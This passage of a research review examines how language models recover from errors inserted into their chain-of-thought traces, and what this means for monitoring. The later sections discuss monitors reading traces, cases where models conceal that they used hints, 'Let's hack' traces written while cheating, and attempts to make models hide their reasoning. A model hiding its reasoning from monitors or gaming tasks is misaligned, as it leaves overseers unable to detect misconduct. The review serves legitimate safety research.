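| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
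| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama reproduced Gemma's ordering at higher rates. Numerical errors spread at about 78% on multistep arithmetic, compared with 12% on GSM8K.

The distilled DeepSeek model is an exception to this pattern. Its accuracy on GSM8K was lower than Llama's on any of the three benchmarks, yet only 5.1% of errors spread. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that taught the model to check its own work. Their sample for this model was also much smaller, at 1,603 continuations, and was skewed toward long, structured traces.

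Jia and Mu do not rule out a simpler explanation, that the model may be copying an answer it has already found. A reasoning model first thinks at length in a separate section and then writes a shorter solution for the user. Jia and Mu put their errors into the numbered steps of that solution. By then the model has normally worked out its answer, and it only has to copy it if the thinking section is still in its input. This is the problem of leaving the answer in the text, except that the answer comes before the error.

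Evidence from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* suggests that the low rate is still real. The researchers edited the thinking itself, deleted everything after the edit, and sampled eight continuations each time. They tested nine open reasoning models, including the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with edits at five positions between 10% and 90% of the way through the trace. The edits included false mathematical facts and incorrect steps. In most conditions, the models returned to the right answer in a majority of continuations for nearly every problem.

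The researchers kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so the problems were easy for these models. But the 600 mathematics problems came from olympiads, and few models of this size could solve them without writing anything down. The logic problems included tracking seven objects as people swap them, which is a small version of composing permutations. So reasoning models can recover from nearly all single errors on tasks where they very probably need the trace.

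### Early errors and late errors

In Jia and Mu's main experiment, 33.5% of errors spread when they came a quarter of the way through the trace, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three-quarters. The number of remaining steps explains part of this decline. When one or two steps remained, 19.7% of errors spread, compared with 41.0% when nine or more remained.

The number of steps left after an error does not fully explain why the rate of spread varies with the error's position. Among traces with three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. A trace with four steps left three-quarters of the way through is longer than one with four steps left a quarter of the way through, and it often comes from a different benchmark. Jia and Mu found that BIG-Bench Hard accounts for most of the rise for late errors.

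In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the effect of an error instead peaked late in the trace. The researchers corrupted one step, deleted the steps after it and measured the model's confidence in the right answer straight away, with no room for further reasoning. Their measure starts from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

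$$m=\frac{\ell_{\text{right}}-\ell_{\text{wrong}}}{S},\qquad \mathrm{NLDD}=100\times\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the right answer, $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any other token, and $S$ is the typical spread of the model's scores. If corruption reduces the margin $m$ from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. A value above 100 means that a wrong token now scores higher than the right one, and a negative value means that the model became more confident in the right answer. The researchers introduced $S$ to make models comparable, but it cancels out of the NLDD because it divides both margins.

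They used 100 questions from each of three tasks. In Dyck-n, the model reads a string of brackets and says which closing bracket comes next. PrOntoQA consists of chains of statements about made-up categories, such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus", and the third task was GSM8K. The average NLDD values were:

| Model | Dyck-n | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
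| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

When Jia and Mu let the models continue writing on GSM8K, only 3.9% of inserted errors led to wrong answers for Gemma and 12.4% for Llama. When the models had to answer immediately, an error removed most or nearly all of the margin, though some of that loss may be due to the missing steps rather than the error.

On Dyck-n, the small effects may have more to do with the choice of error. The trace records each bracket and the current depth, and a typical corruption changes the depth from 2 to 1. The model can usually ignore that number, because the answer depends on which bracket is still open. Gemma's Dyck-n figure is hard to interpret because the researchers say they kept only questions the model had answered correctly, but its accuracy on the task was 0%.

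Gemma's −52.5 on PrOntoQA means it became more confident in the right answer when a step was wrong, although its accuracy was 99%. The researchers conclude that Gemma had already computed the answer and that the trace was a rationalisation. They did not run the natural check, which is to measure how well Gemma does on PrOntoQA without a trace.

They report that the effect of an error peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, but the step counts in their results give a wider range. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K and between steps 9 and 11 of 12 on Dyck-n. On PrOntoQA, it came at step 11 of 16 for Gemma and at the last step for the other two models.

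A late peak here is compatible with the opposite trend in Jia and Mu's data. If the model can keep writing, a late error has few steps left to affect, and most of the correct working is already there. But a model that must answer immediately probably uses the wrong value near the end for its answer. Neither trend shows which steps the model most needed to write.

### What counts as difficulty

Jia and Mu report that task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained deviance in whether an error spreads, while the type of error accounts for 0.8%. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits yes-or-no outcomes, much as variance does for ordinary numbers. To get these figures, they fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations, adding the type of error first, then difficulty, then the interaction between the two, and recorded how much each addition improved the fit.

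The percentages depend on which factor goes in first, because difficulty and error type are correlated in the data. When difficulty goes in first, it gets 96.7% and error type gets 2.9%. Jia and Mu rightly say that difficulty comes out far ahead in either order. The figure has bigger problems than its dependence on order.

One is that it describes only the deviance that the regression explains, which is about 11% of the total by a rough calculation from the published counts. The regression does not capture most of what determines whether a particular error spreads.

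Another problem is that the regression represents difficulty as four steps: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BIG-Bench Hard, and multistep arithmetic. These differ in subject, answer format and much else besides difficulty. The top step also contains only numerical errors. On the same arithmetic task, text errors spread at 18.6% and numerical errors at 64.5%, a difference of 46 points due to the type of error alone. Because the regression includes no text errors on that step, it can't separate the effect of error type from that of difficulty there, and the high rate is counted as an effect of difficulty.

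Human readers also disagreed with some of the automatic labels on BIG-Bench Hard. Two people independently read 500 of the continuations and agreed with each other every time on whether an error had spread. They agreed with the automatic label in all 30 cases they checked from GSM8K and MMLU, but in only 21 of 35 from BIG-Bench Hard. In the other 14, the model had answered correctly but the scoring program had missed it, usually because it picked up a stray letter "A" from the text.

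If the same proportion holds throughout, the 40.9% rate on BIG-Bench Hard falls to about 25%, only slightly above MMLU's 22.3%. In a random sample from the 500, errors also spread more often on BIG-Bench Hard (6 of 25) than on MMLU (4 of 27), but the sample is too small to show that the rates differ. The comparison between GSM8K and multistep arithmetic is less vulnerable to this problem because both have numerical answers.

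Jia and Mu regard the differences within MMLU as their cleanest evidence, because all its questions have four choices and received the same kinds of error. Errors spread 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% of the time in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

But the experiment used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, and on a test with four choices some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose Gemma either knows an answer or guesses at random. To score 36%, it would know about 15% of the answers and guess another 21% correctly, so nearly three in five of the selected questions would be lucky guesses. In psychology, about one in forty would be. A confident false statement can easily change a guessed answer, which would produce the same gradient even if Gemma needed its trace equally often in both subjects.

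### Comparing the rates with need

Jia and Mu's "base accuracy" is accuracy with a trace, and they did not measure accuracy without one, even in the appendices. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested the same Gemma model on the same three benchmarks, once prompting it to reason step by step and once prompting it to answer immediately. Their accuracies with a trace are within three points of Jia and Mu's, so the comparison is reasonable.

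On GSM8K, Gemma answered 89.2% of the questions correctly with a trace and 24.9% without one. It therefore needed the trace for at least 64.3% and at most 75.1% of the questions, or 72% to 84% of those it got right with a trace.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Correct answers that needed the trace | Errors that spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24.9% | 89.2% | 72–84% | 3.9% |
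| MMLU | 71.4% | 73.8% | 3–39% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.8% | 58.7% | 13–84% | 40.9% |

Gemma needed its trace most clearly on GSM8K, where errors spread least. The range for BIG-Bench Hard is too wide to rank it, but the ranges for GSM8K and MMLU do not overlap, and their order is the opposite of what we would expect if errors spread more where the trace is necessary.

Gemma's high recovery rate on GSM8K is hard to reconcile with the first half of the hypothesis, that errors in a necessary trace propagate. Even if every error that spread was in a trace Gemma needed, it would still have recovered from about 95% of the errors in necessary traces, assuming the inserted errors were evenly distributed over the questions. Jia and Mu explain recovery on GSM8K by "arithmetic shortcuts" that let the model reach the answer without the altered text. Such shortcuts may let Gemma redo a single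 step, but it cannot be using them to solve the whole problem, or its accuracy without a trace would be far above 25%.

Gemma's need for its trace cannot explain the high rate of spread on multistep arithmetic either. Even if Gemma always needed its trace there, that would be 1.4 times the lower limit for GSM8K, but changed numbers spread 7.5 times as often on multistep arithmetic as on GSM8K. Numerical errors also spread more than three times as often as text errors on multistep arithmetic, and need cannot explain that difference because it does not depend on which error an experimenter inserts.

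Llama's figures suggest the same pattern but are less reliable. Sprague and colleagues measured its accuracy without a trace at 18.5% on GSM8K, 67.5% on MMLU and 45.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, so it too appears to need its trace most where errors spread least. But its accuracies with a trace were 23 to 32 points higher in their experiment than in Jia and Mu's. On MMLU, Llama even scored lower with a trace in Jia and Mu's experiment than without one in Sprague and colleagues'. Some of Llama's apparent difficulty must therefore come from the prompt or the scoring.

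The second half of the hypothesis, that a trace is necessary if an inserted error spreads through it, is in doubt because the highest rate for any MMLU subject, 53.7%, was for "global facts". This subject consists of questions about world statistics and similar facts, which a model can either recall or not, so writing intermediate steps should help very little. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the benefit of traces on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output. The high rate for "global facts" may occur because a model with a weak memory of the right figure will use a wrong one inserted in its trace.

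That one rate is uncertain because it comes from 54 continuations. Each question could contribute up to 15, so they could come from as few as four questions.

Within BIG-Bench Hard, the task most like composing permutations is tracking shuffled objects, where people swap items and the model says who ends up with what. Inserted errors spread at a rate of only 18.5% on this serial task, the second-lowest of the 18 tasks listed. The rate was 85.1% on "sports understanding", where the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Scoring failures could have raised either rate but not lowered it, so the low rate on the serial task is more reliable than the high one.

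These experiments show that the written reasoning influences the answer. Gemma had answered every question correctly before the edit, and Jia and Mu always took its most likely token, so it would have given the same answer again without the edit. The edits therefore caused the wrong answers that followed 64.5% of numerical errors on multistep arithmetic. A low rate of wrong answers is less informative, because a model can recover from one bad line by relying on the rest of its trace.

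To test whether needing the trace affects how often inserted errors spread, an experimenter could compare the rate on questions the model can answer without a trace with the rate on questions it can't. GSM8K would suit this well. Jia and Mu kept 760 of its questions for Gemma, which could probably answer between 120 and 210 of them without a trace, enough for a useful comparison with the rest.

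## How models recover from inserted errors

When Jia and Mu inserted errors into Gemma's GSM8K traces, the model nearly always recovered, even though it needed a trace to solve most of those problems. It must therefore have corrected the errors as it continued writing.

### Three routes back to the right value

Suppose a question asks for the sum of 3, 5, 6, 2 and 4 modulo 7. The model writes the running totals 3, 1, 0 and 2, and an experimenter changes the last of these to 5. If the model follows the error, it adds 4 to 5 and writes 2. It can still reach the right total, 6, in three ways:

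- Recomputing from the question. The model ignores the written totals and adds all five numbers in one forward pass. This works only if a sum of that length is within its latent reach.
- Redoing the step from earlier text. The model takes the 0 from line 3 and adds 2 and 4.
- Noticing the error and saying so. The model writes that line 4 should be 2, and continues from there.

An announced correction does not reveal where the new value came from, because the model still has to get the 2 either from the question or from line 3. When the model says nothing, the two sources also lead to the same 6. An experimenter could separate them by raising every earlier total by 4 as well, so that lines 1 to 3 read 0, 5 and 4:

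| What the model does | Next total, only line 4 wrong | Next total, lines 1 to 3 also shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Follows line 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Redoes the step from an earlier line | 6 | 3 |
| Recomputes from the question | 6 | 6 |

Researchers can also hide the question if each line of the trace includes its full calculation. A model that reads "3 + 4 = 6" can still find the mistake, but it can't recompute anything from the question.

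The share of corrections that models announce is hard to measure. Jia and Mu had a language model sort 15,336 recoveries under four differently worded prompts, and the share it labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human readers' judgments were closest to the labels from the prompt that gave 89%, so most of these recoveries were probably silent.

### Why late errors spread more in some tasks and less in others

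In a running total, recomputing from the question gets harder the later the error comes. After an error in line $k$, the next total depends on $k+1$ numbers from the question, while redoing the step from line $k-1$ takes only two numbers. A model that can add four numbers internally could therefore recover from an error in line 2 by recomputing from the question, but not from one in line 40. If it went back to the line before the error instead, both errors would be equally easy to repair.

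*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) tested fine-tuned models that tracked running sums or A5 permutations. The models mostly followed errors inserted after roughly the first three to four steps and often recomputed earlier ones, though errors in A5 tracking did not always propagate. Recomputing from the question would produce this increase in error-following at later steps. The models could still need the trace for A5 even though some errors did not propagate, because a model can repair one line from the line before it.

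On ordinary benchmarks, late errors spread less than early ones. A late step in a word problem usually combines one or two earlier results with a number from the question, so redoing it is no harder than redoing an early step. A late error also leaves fewer steps that can use the wrong value. In a running total, by contrast, every later value depends on the wrong one.

Errors caused by simulated hardware faults, rather than written into the text, also follow the benchmark pattern. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) simulated these faults in a Phi language model between the 2nd and 64th generation steps. On GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model was less likely to recover from earlier faults.

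### Large errors, stray typos and repeated errors

An early study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), showed that recovery depends heavily on what the error looks like and the text around it. Yee, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of mathematical word problems. They changed one number in a correct trace, deleted what followed and had the model continue. They checked by hand that each error would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it.

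Three annotators then sorted the recoveries. Yee and colleagues describe a recovery as faithful when the model identifies its error, but their annotation rules also count recoveries in which the model recalculates, or writes the correct value straight after the wrong one, without comment. "Visible repairs" is a safer name for these recoveries. In the remaining recoveries, the text either contained no sign of a repair or became incoherent before the right value appeared.

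One experiment compared adding 1 to a number with adding 101. The results on GSM8K were:

| Model | Recovered | With a visible repair | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% → 98% | 51% → 81% | 28% → 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% → 90% | 3% → 2% | 65% → 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% → 79% | 3% → 7% | 29% → 72% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, but only GPT-4 did so mainly by writing out the correction. In the more recent experiments, Gemma recovered no more often from larger errors. However, the errors in those experiments were much smaller, and the largest only roughly doubled a number.

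In another experiment, Yee and colleagues replaced ten letters at random in the text before the error. Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, almost always without a visible repair. GPT-4's rate rose from 79% to 83%, and Llama 3's from 42% to 52%. The researchers think the typos led the models to expect mistakes. Since the typos contain no information about the arithmetic, Claude must already have been able to recover from the additional errors. A model may therefore follow an error that it could have repaired. Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes raised Claude's recovery rate only to 77%, though its visible repairs rose from 3% to 16%.

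GPT-4 was also tested on three kinds of error. It recovered from 95% of errors on GSM8K when it could copy the correct figure from the question or from earlier in the text. It recovered from 79% when the wrong figure was the result of a new calculation, but from only 26% when the wrong result appeared twice. For example, in one problem Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, who has $100, but the trace gives Samantha $123 in one line and uses $123 again in the next.

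The drop suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on the written figures, since repeating the $123 should make little difference to a model that recomputed everything from the question. The comparison is imperfect because a repeated result also puts the cut later in the trace.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Reasoning models can also recover from an error after they finish thinking, when they write their answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking section and let the models continue. They then scored the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer separately.

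On GSM8K, three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking but still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. In one example, the thinking arrives at $20, but the model gives the correct answer, $18. The models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. By contrast, Qwen3-4B recovered within its thinking in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on the harder MATH-500. It gave the right answer after a wrong conclusion in 20% and 11% of cases, respectively.

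Phan and colleagues checked whether the models had remembered the answers or solved the problem again from the question. The researchers found the same pattern on newly written problems and when they hid the question, so the models cannot be recovering only by recomputing from the question. The false sum was still in the text, and a model could correct it by adding 3 and 4 again. The model can also redo some of the working in the answer section, so these recoveries may need very little latent computation.

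### How training teaches a model to follow or skip a step

In small transformers, the training text alone can determine whether a model follows a written step. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* trained three-layer models on two million short chains of arithmetic modulo 97, such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

The task has two stages, a multiplication and then an addition or subtraction. The researchers damaged some of the training chains by putting a random number into the question or in place of the written product, but kept the original final answer. After training, they replaced the product in new chains and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, if the written product is changed from 18 to 30, a model that uses it answers 11, while a model that skips it still answers 96.

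Models trained on clean chains followed almost every replacement. Computing the answer directly from the question would have fit those chains equally well, but the models learned the simpler rule of using the written step. They kept using this rule as long as few of the written products were wrong. Above a threshold error rate, which depended on how often the question was also wrong, inserted errors had little effect on the answers.

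One run had errors in 1% of questions and 10% of written products. The model first learned to use the written product, which made it right about 90% of the time. Later it learned to skip the product and was right about 99% of the time. For a period in between, it detected when the question and the written product disagreed but did not resolve the conflict, and instead spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers.

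The models relied on the written step for longer when the gap in complexity between the question and the step was larger. When the first stage took two operations, as in $(a+b)\times c$, instead of one, they tolerated more noise before they began to skip the written step. This supports a loose form of the idea that errors spread where the written step handles more of the computation. But models with the same three-layer design could learn to do without the step, so errors spread in the clean runs because of the strategy those models had learned, not because of a limit in their architecture. Five-layer models switched to skipping the step sooner, and the timing varied between random seeds.

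Training also matters in large models, according to Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*. They inserted whole arguments instead of single errors. For each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, from programming to law, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed it at the start of the thinking section of 12 open reasoning models and let them continue, then compared the result with an ordinary run. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it met two conditions:

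- In both runs, the model never changed its conclusion between one part of the text and the next without identifying what was wrong.
- The inserted argument changed the conclusion of either the model's own reasoning or its answer.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they changed their conclusion after the inserted argument without explaining why. These failures include silent corrections, in which the model's answer departs from the flawed reasoning without saying so. Models were faithful in 24% of programming cases and 28% of mathematical ones, compared with 70% of legal ones. Han and colleagues suggest that a mathematical error must be corrected for the solution to work, whereas a legal argument can often support either conclusion.

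The second condition makes the score hard to interpret. A model that points out the flaw and returns to its original conclusion in both its reasoning and its answer has given what most people would call an ideal response. But the paper's formula counts the model as unfaithful, because neither conclusion changed between the two runs.

Reinforcement learning lowered the scores of two models that had already been fine-tuned on worked examples, from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to rewards that depend mainly on format and the correct answer, not on whether the text supports that answer. But a model that had become better at resisting false arguments would also score lower. Reinforcement learning applied directly to MiMo's base model barely changed its score, which was 59% before and after.

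### Using a trace and deferring to it

A model can benefit from its trace without following it when other information contradicts it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* measured these two effects separately on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers made two versions of the evidence for each question, for example with different birthplaces for the same person, and had a model write a trace from each. They then paired each trace with the other version of the evidence and recorded whether the answer followed the trace or the evidence.

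The models received the old trace in two settings. In continuation, the trace was in the model's own thinking section, and the model answered straight after it. In a separate call, a new user message contained the trace, followed by the evidence. When the trace agreed with the evidence, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA by 4.7 points in both settings. When they disagreed, the model followed the current evidence in 24% of cases in continuation and 78% in a separate call. Across three models and two datasets, the separate call raised this rate by 30 to 61 points, while the benefit of having a trace differed by at most 5 points between the settings.

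Much of the gap came from the order of the text. In two of the three models, putting the evidence before the trace in the separate call removed 60% to 91% of it. How often a model follows a false trace is therefore a poor measure of how much it needs a trace, since changing the format can alter the first and barely affect the second.

The researchers also tried to make Qwen3-14B correct its outdated traces. Telling it to check the trace against the evidence did not help. It followed the trace in 74% of cases with this instruction and 72% without it. When it could reason again from the start, with the old trace presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the trace in 4% of cases and the evidence in 87%. The outdated traces consistently support the wrong conclusion, so they resemble a rewritten trace more than one with a single damaged line. Even so, the results suggest that room to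 write new reasoning matters more for recovery than a warning does.

### Signs of an error inside the model

A model's activations can contain information about an error even when its text never mentions the error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. The errors were the models' own rather than inserted.

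The researchers measured the probe by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen2.5-3B on 200 mathematics problems, the probe scored 0.95. On a smaller set, it scored 0.79 after the first step alone, while a classifier given the words of that step scored 0.59. When asked, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

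The signal could partly reflect question difficulty, since hard questions produce more wrong traces. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared correct and wrong traces for the same question. The wrong ones still had clearly higher error scores in three of four models. The fourth, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, showed no such difference, though its comparison covered only 14 questions.

They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers:

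- Removing the error direction from the model's vectors while it wrote raised accuracy by at most 4 points.
- Choosing the trace with the lowest error score out of 12 gave 62% accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model. A majority vote gave 75%, and at least one of the 12 was right 88% of the time.
- Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even when the researchers asked only after answers they knew to be wrong, the gain was 1 point.
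- Blending in vectors from a correct trace in equal parts reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal indicates errors but does not cause the model to correct them. The last experiment supports this only weakly, because mixing vectors from two different texts may have disrupted the computation. One variant, which subtracted the error direction, raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the percentages in that test are consistent with a sample of only about 15 problems.

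Similarly, Jia and Mu's probes could predict whether an inserted error would spread, but pushing the model's vectors along one of the probes' directions did not change the outcome. A stronger push along eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases in which the error had spread.

Phan and colleagues had more success with a different direction. They took the average difference between a model's vectors when it answered correctly after corrupted reasoning and when it answered correctly after sound reasoning. Adding this difference made models better at detecting mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. Their direction came from cases in which the model had recovered, whereas Yuan and colleagues' probe learned to separate right traces from wrong ones. Some internal signals may therefore help models correct mistakes even if a general sign of error does not.

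### When a recovery is robust and when it is unfaithful

A recovery is robust if the model ends up with the answer that the question and the available evidence support. Whether it is also unfaithful depends on the text that the model leaves behind:

| What the model writes after the error | Robust | Does the finished text account for the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the error and uses the correct value | Yes | Yes |
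| Uses the correct value without comment | Yes | Only if the reader disregards the wrong line |
| Keeps the wrong value, then gives the right answer | Yes | No |

The last case is evidence that the model's own trace was inaccurate only if the model made the error. If an experimenter inserted the error, the original trace may still have been accurate.

Returning to the original answer is not always a sign of robustness. In the experiments with conflicting evidence, the facts given to the model had changed, so a model that stuck to its earlier conclusion was wrong. Robustness therefore has to be judged against the current evidence, not the model's answer before the edit.

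Models recover less often from their own mistakes than from inserted errors. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model that Phan and colleagues tested reached a wrong conclusion in its unedited thinking on 17.5% of GSM8K questions, and gave the right answer in only about one in nine of those cases. This is partly because models make their own mistakes mostly on questions they find hard, whereas the inserted errors also occurred on questions they could easily solve.

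## What serial necessity gives someone who monitors the reasoning

Unlike an experimenter who inserts an error, someone monitoring a deployed model doesn't know beforehand what, if anything, is wrong with the trace. They have only the trace, the model's actions and perhaps the prompt to judge whether the model is doing something its users or developers would object to. A trace with no sign of misconduct is reassuring only if misconduct would have left a sign, and serial necessity is one reason to expect that it would.

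### From long plans to readable traces

Korbak and colleagues begin with the harms they consider most severe, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, or a model copying its own weights off the developer's servers without anyone noticing. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Such acts take planning, and to plan, a model has to store intermediate results and work on them further.
2. In a transformer, any long enough chain of such steps passes through written tokens at some point.
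3. By default, people can understand those tokens.
4. A monitor that reads the trace can therefore see part of the plan, and can block the action or send it to a person for review.

The theory of serial tasks supports only the second step, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalise as opaque serial depth. The first step is a claim about what harmful acts involve, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

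Models also write out reasoning that they could do without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. Models that cheat on a task have often written something like "Let's hack" in their traces, and nobody knows how much of this comes from need and how much from habit. A habit can disappear if a model learns that someone reads its traces, or if training rewards short ones.

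A clean trace is also stronger evidence of good behaviour when misconduct needs the trace. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of runs involve misconduct and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If misconduct always needs the trace and the monitor detects it there 99% of the time, a clean trace lowers the probability of misconduct from 1% to 0.01%. If half of all misconduct leaves no sign in the trace, a clean trace lowers it only to about 0.5%. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model doesn't need to think out loud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but doesn't provide strong evidence of safety.

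*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) describes two roles a trace can play. A trace is a rationalisation if the model writes it to justify an answer it reached in some other way, and a computation if the task is too hard for the model without writing. Unlike a rationalisation, which can leave out anything, a computation has to contain whatever the model needs to read back. The same trace may still rationalise other parts of the answer.

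### Hints that a model has to work out

Many tests of faithfulness add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and its trace never mentions the professor, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. Earlier studies found that models often omit the hint in this way. Emmons and colleagues asked whether models still omit it when they have to compute what it means.

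In tests on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Google's Gemini models followed simple hints more often than they chose the same answer without a hint, and they often concealed that they had used the hint. They followed complex hints hardly more often than they chose those answers without a hint, and when they did follow one, they wrote out the calculation.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment with 11 models from six families. In one complex hint, the letters are numbered from A = 0 and the answer is the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 and makes the hinted answer C. For each model, they used 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, which made it less likely to pick the hinted wrong answer just because it couldn't solve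 the question.

Every model followed simple hints without disclosing them at a rate above the no-hint baseline. The difference ranged from 3 points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B.

Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints more than any other model but was in the middle of the range for concealing that it had done so. GPT-5.5 concealed this most and was only moderately susceptible to hints. Concealment matters more to a monitor, because a model that rarely misbehaves but hides it well is harder to catch.

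The result for complex hints is weaker evidence than it looks. Dhoot and Hao point out that the models may have ignored these hints, either because they could not decode them or because they were less inclined to follow them. If so, the models had nothing to disclose. OpenAI excludes questions from its own tests of this kind when the hint does not make the target behaviour more frequent, because a monitor would then have nothing to detect.

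### Making sure the model uses the clue

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. METR collected 199 hard math problems with whole-number answers and kept those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It then added a clue to the answer and a prompt that strongly pushed the model to use it. Without such a prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many clues more than 85% of the time. If the model got a problem right after the clue and prompt were added, it had almost certainly used the clue.

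Whole-number answers mattered because models can guess on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA without any clues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 52 questions wrong on its first attempt and 16 of those right on its second. In a test with clues, someone could have mistaken those 16 correct answers for hidden use of a clue.

The 131 clues ranged from a line of code containing the answer to puzzles set out in emails. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase, which has 54, making the answer 4,056. METR tested whether each model needed a trace for each clue by making it answer immediately, without one. METR counted the trace as necessary if the model was right at most 1% of the time without it and at least 95% of the time with it. The second condition ruled out clues that were simply too hard for the model.

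METR used two standards of faithfulness. A trace met the strict standard if it acknowledged the clue, and the relaxed standard if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The trace attributes the instruction to multiply 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 to get 23. It fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the numbers, but it meets the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

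Among 21,272 runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B in which the trace was necessary, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on complex clues. This fits the necessity argument, which implies that the model will write out the calculation but not that it will disclose where the calculation came from.

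METR then had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, given the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue itself. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that had used one, and about 99% even when the clue was so easy that the model never needed a trace to solve it. In these traces the model often did not acknowledge the clue, but the detector could still tell it had been used, for example because the trace contained no serious attempt to solve the problem.

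The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue. If only one run in 1,000 used a clue, about 97% of the detector's flags would be false alarms. The runs with clues used problems that were too hard for the model, while the runs without clues used problems it had solved before, so the detector may have reacted partly to difficulty. METR acknowledges this mismatch and also that using a clue when told to is a strained stand-in for misconduct.

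METR and Emmons et al. also pressed models to hide their reasoning. The models mostly failed when they needed the written reasoning, but METR cautions that its attempts do not show that the models are unable to hide it.

### Which models need the trace for which hints

Dhoot and Hao also measured how much each model needed its trace to decode a hint, using the gap between its accuracy with and without one. They used five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty. All the examples here point to C:

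| Kind of hint | Example | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (D × V + X) mod 4 | 3 × 21 + 23 = 86, remainder 2 |
| Large product | (381 × 350) mod 4 | 133,350, remainder 2 |
| Iteration | Start at 3 and replace x with (83x + 15) mod 97 three times, then take the result mod 4 | 70, 5, 42, remainder 2 |
| Deduction | The answer is not A, and its position is odd | C is third |
| Indirection | Find m = (D + V) mod 4, then read position m of CBDA, counting from 0 | m = 0 |

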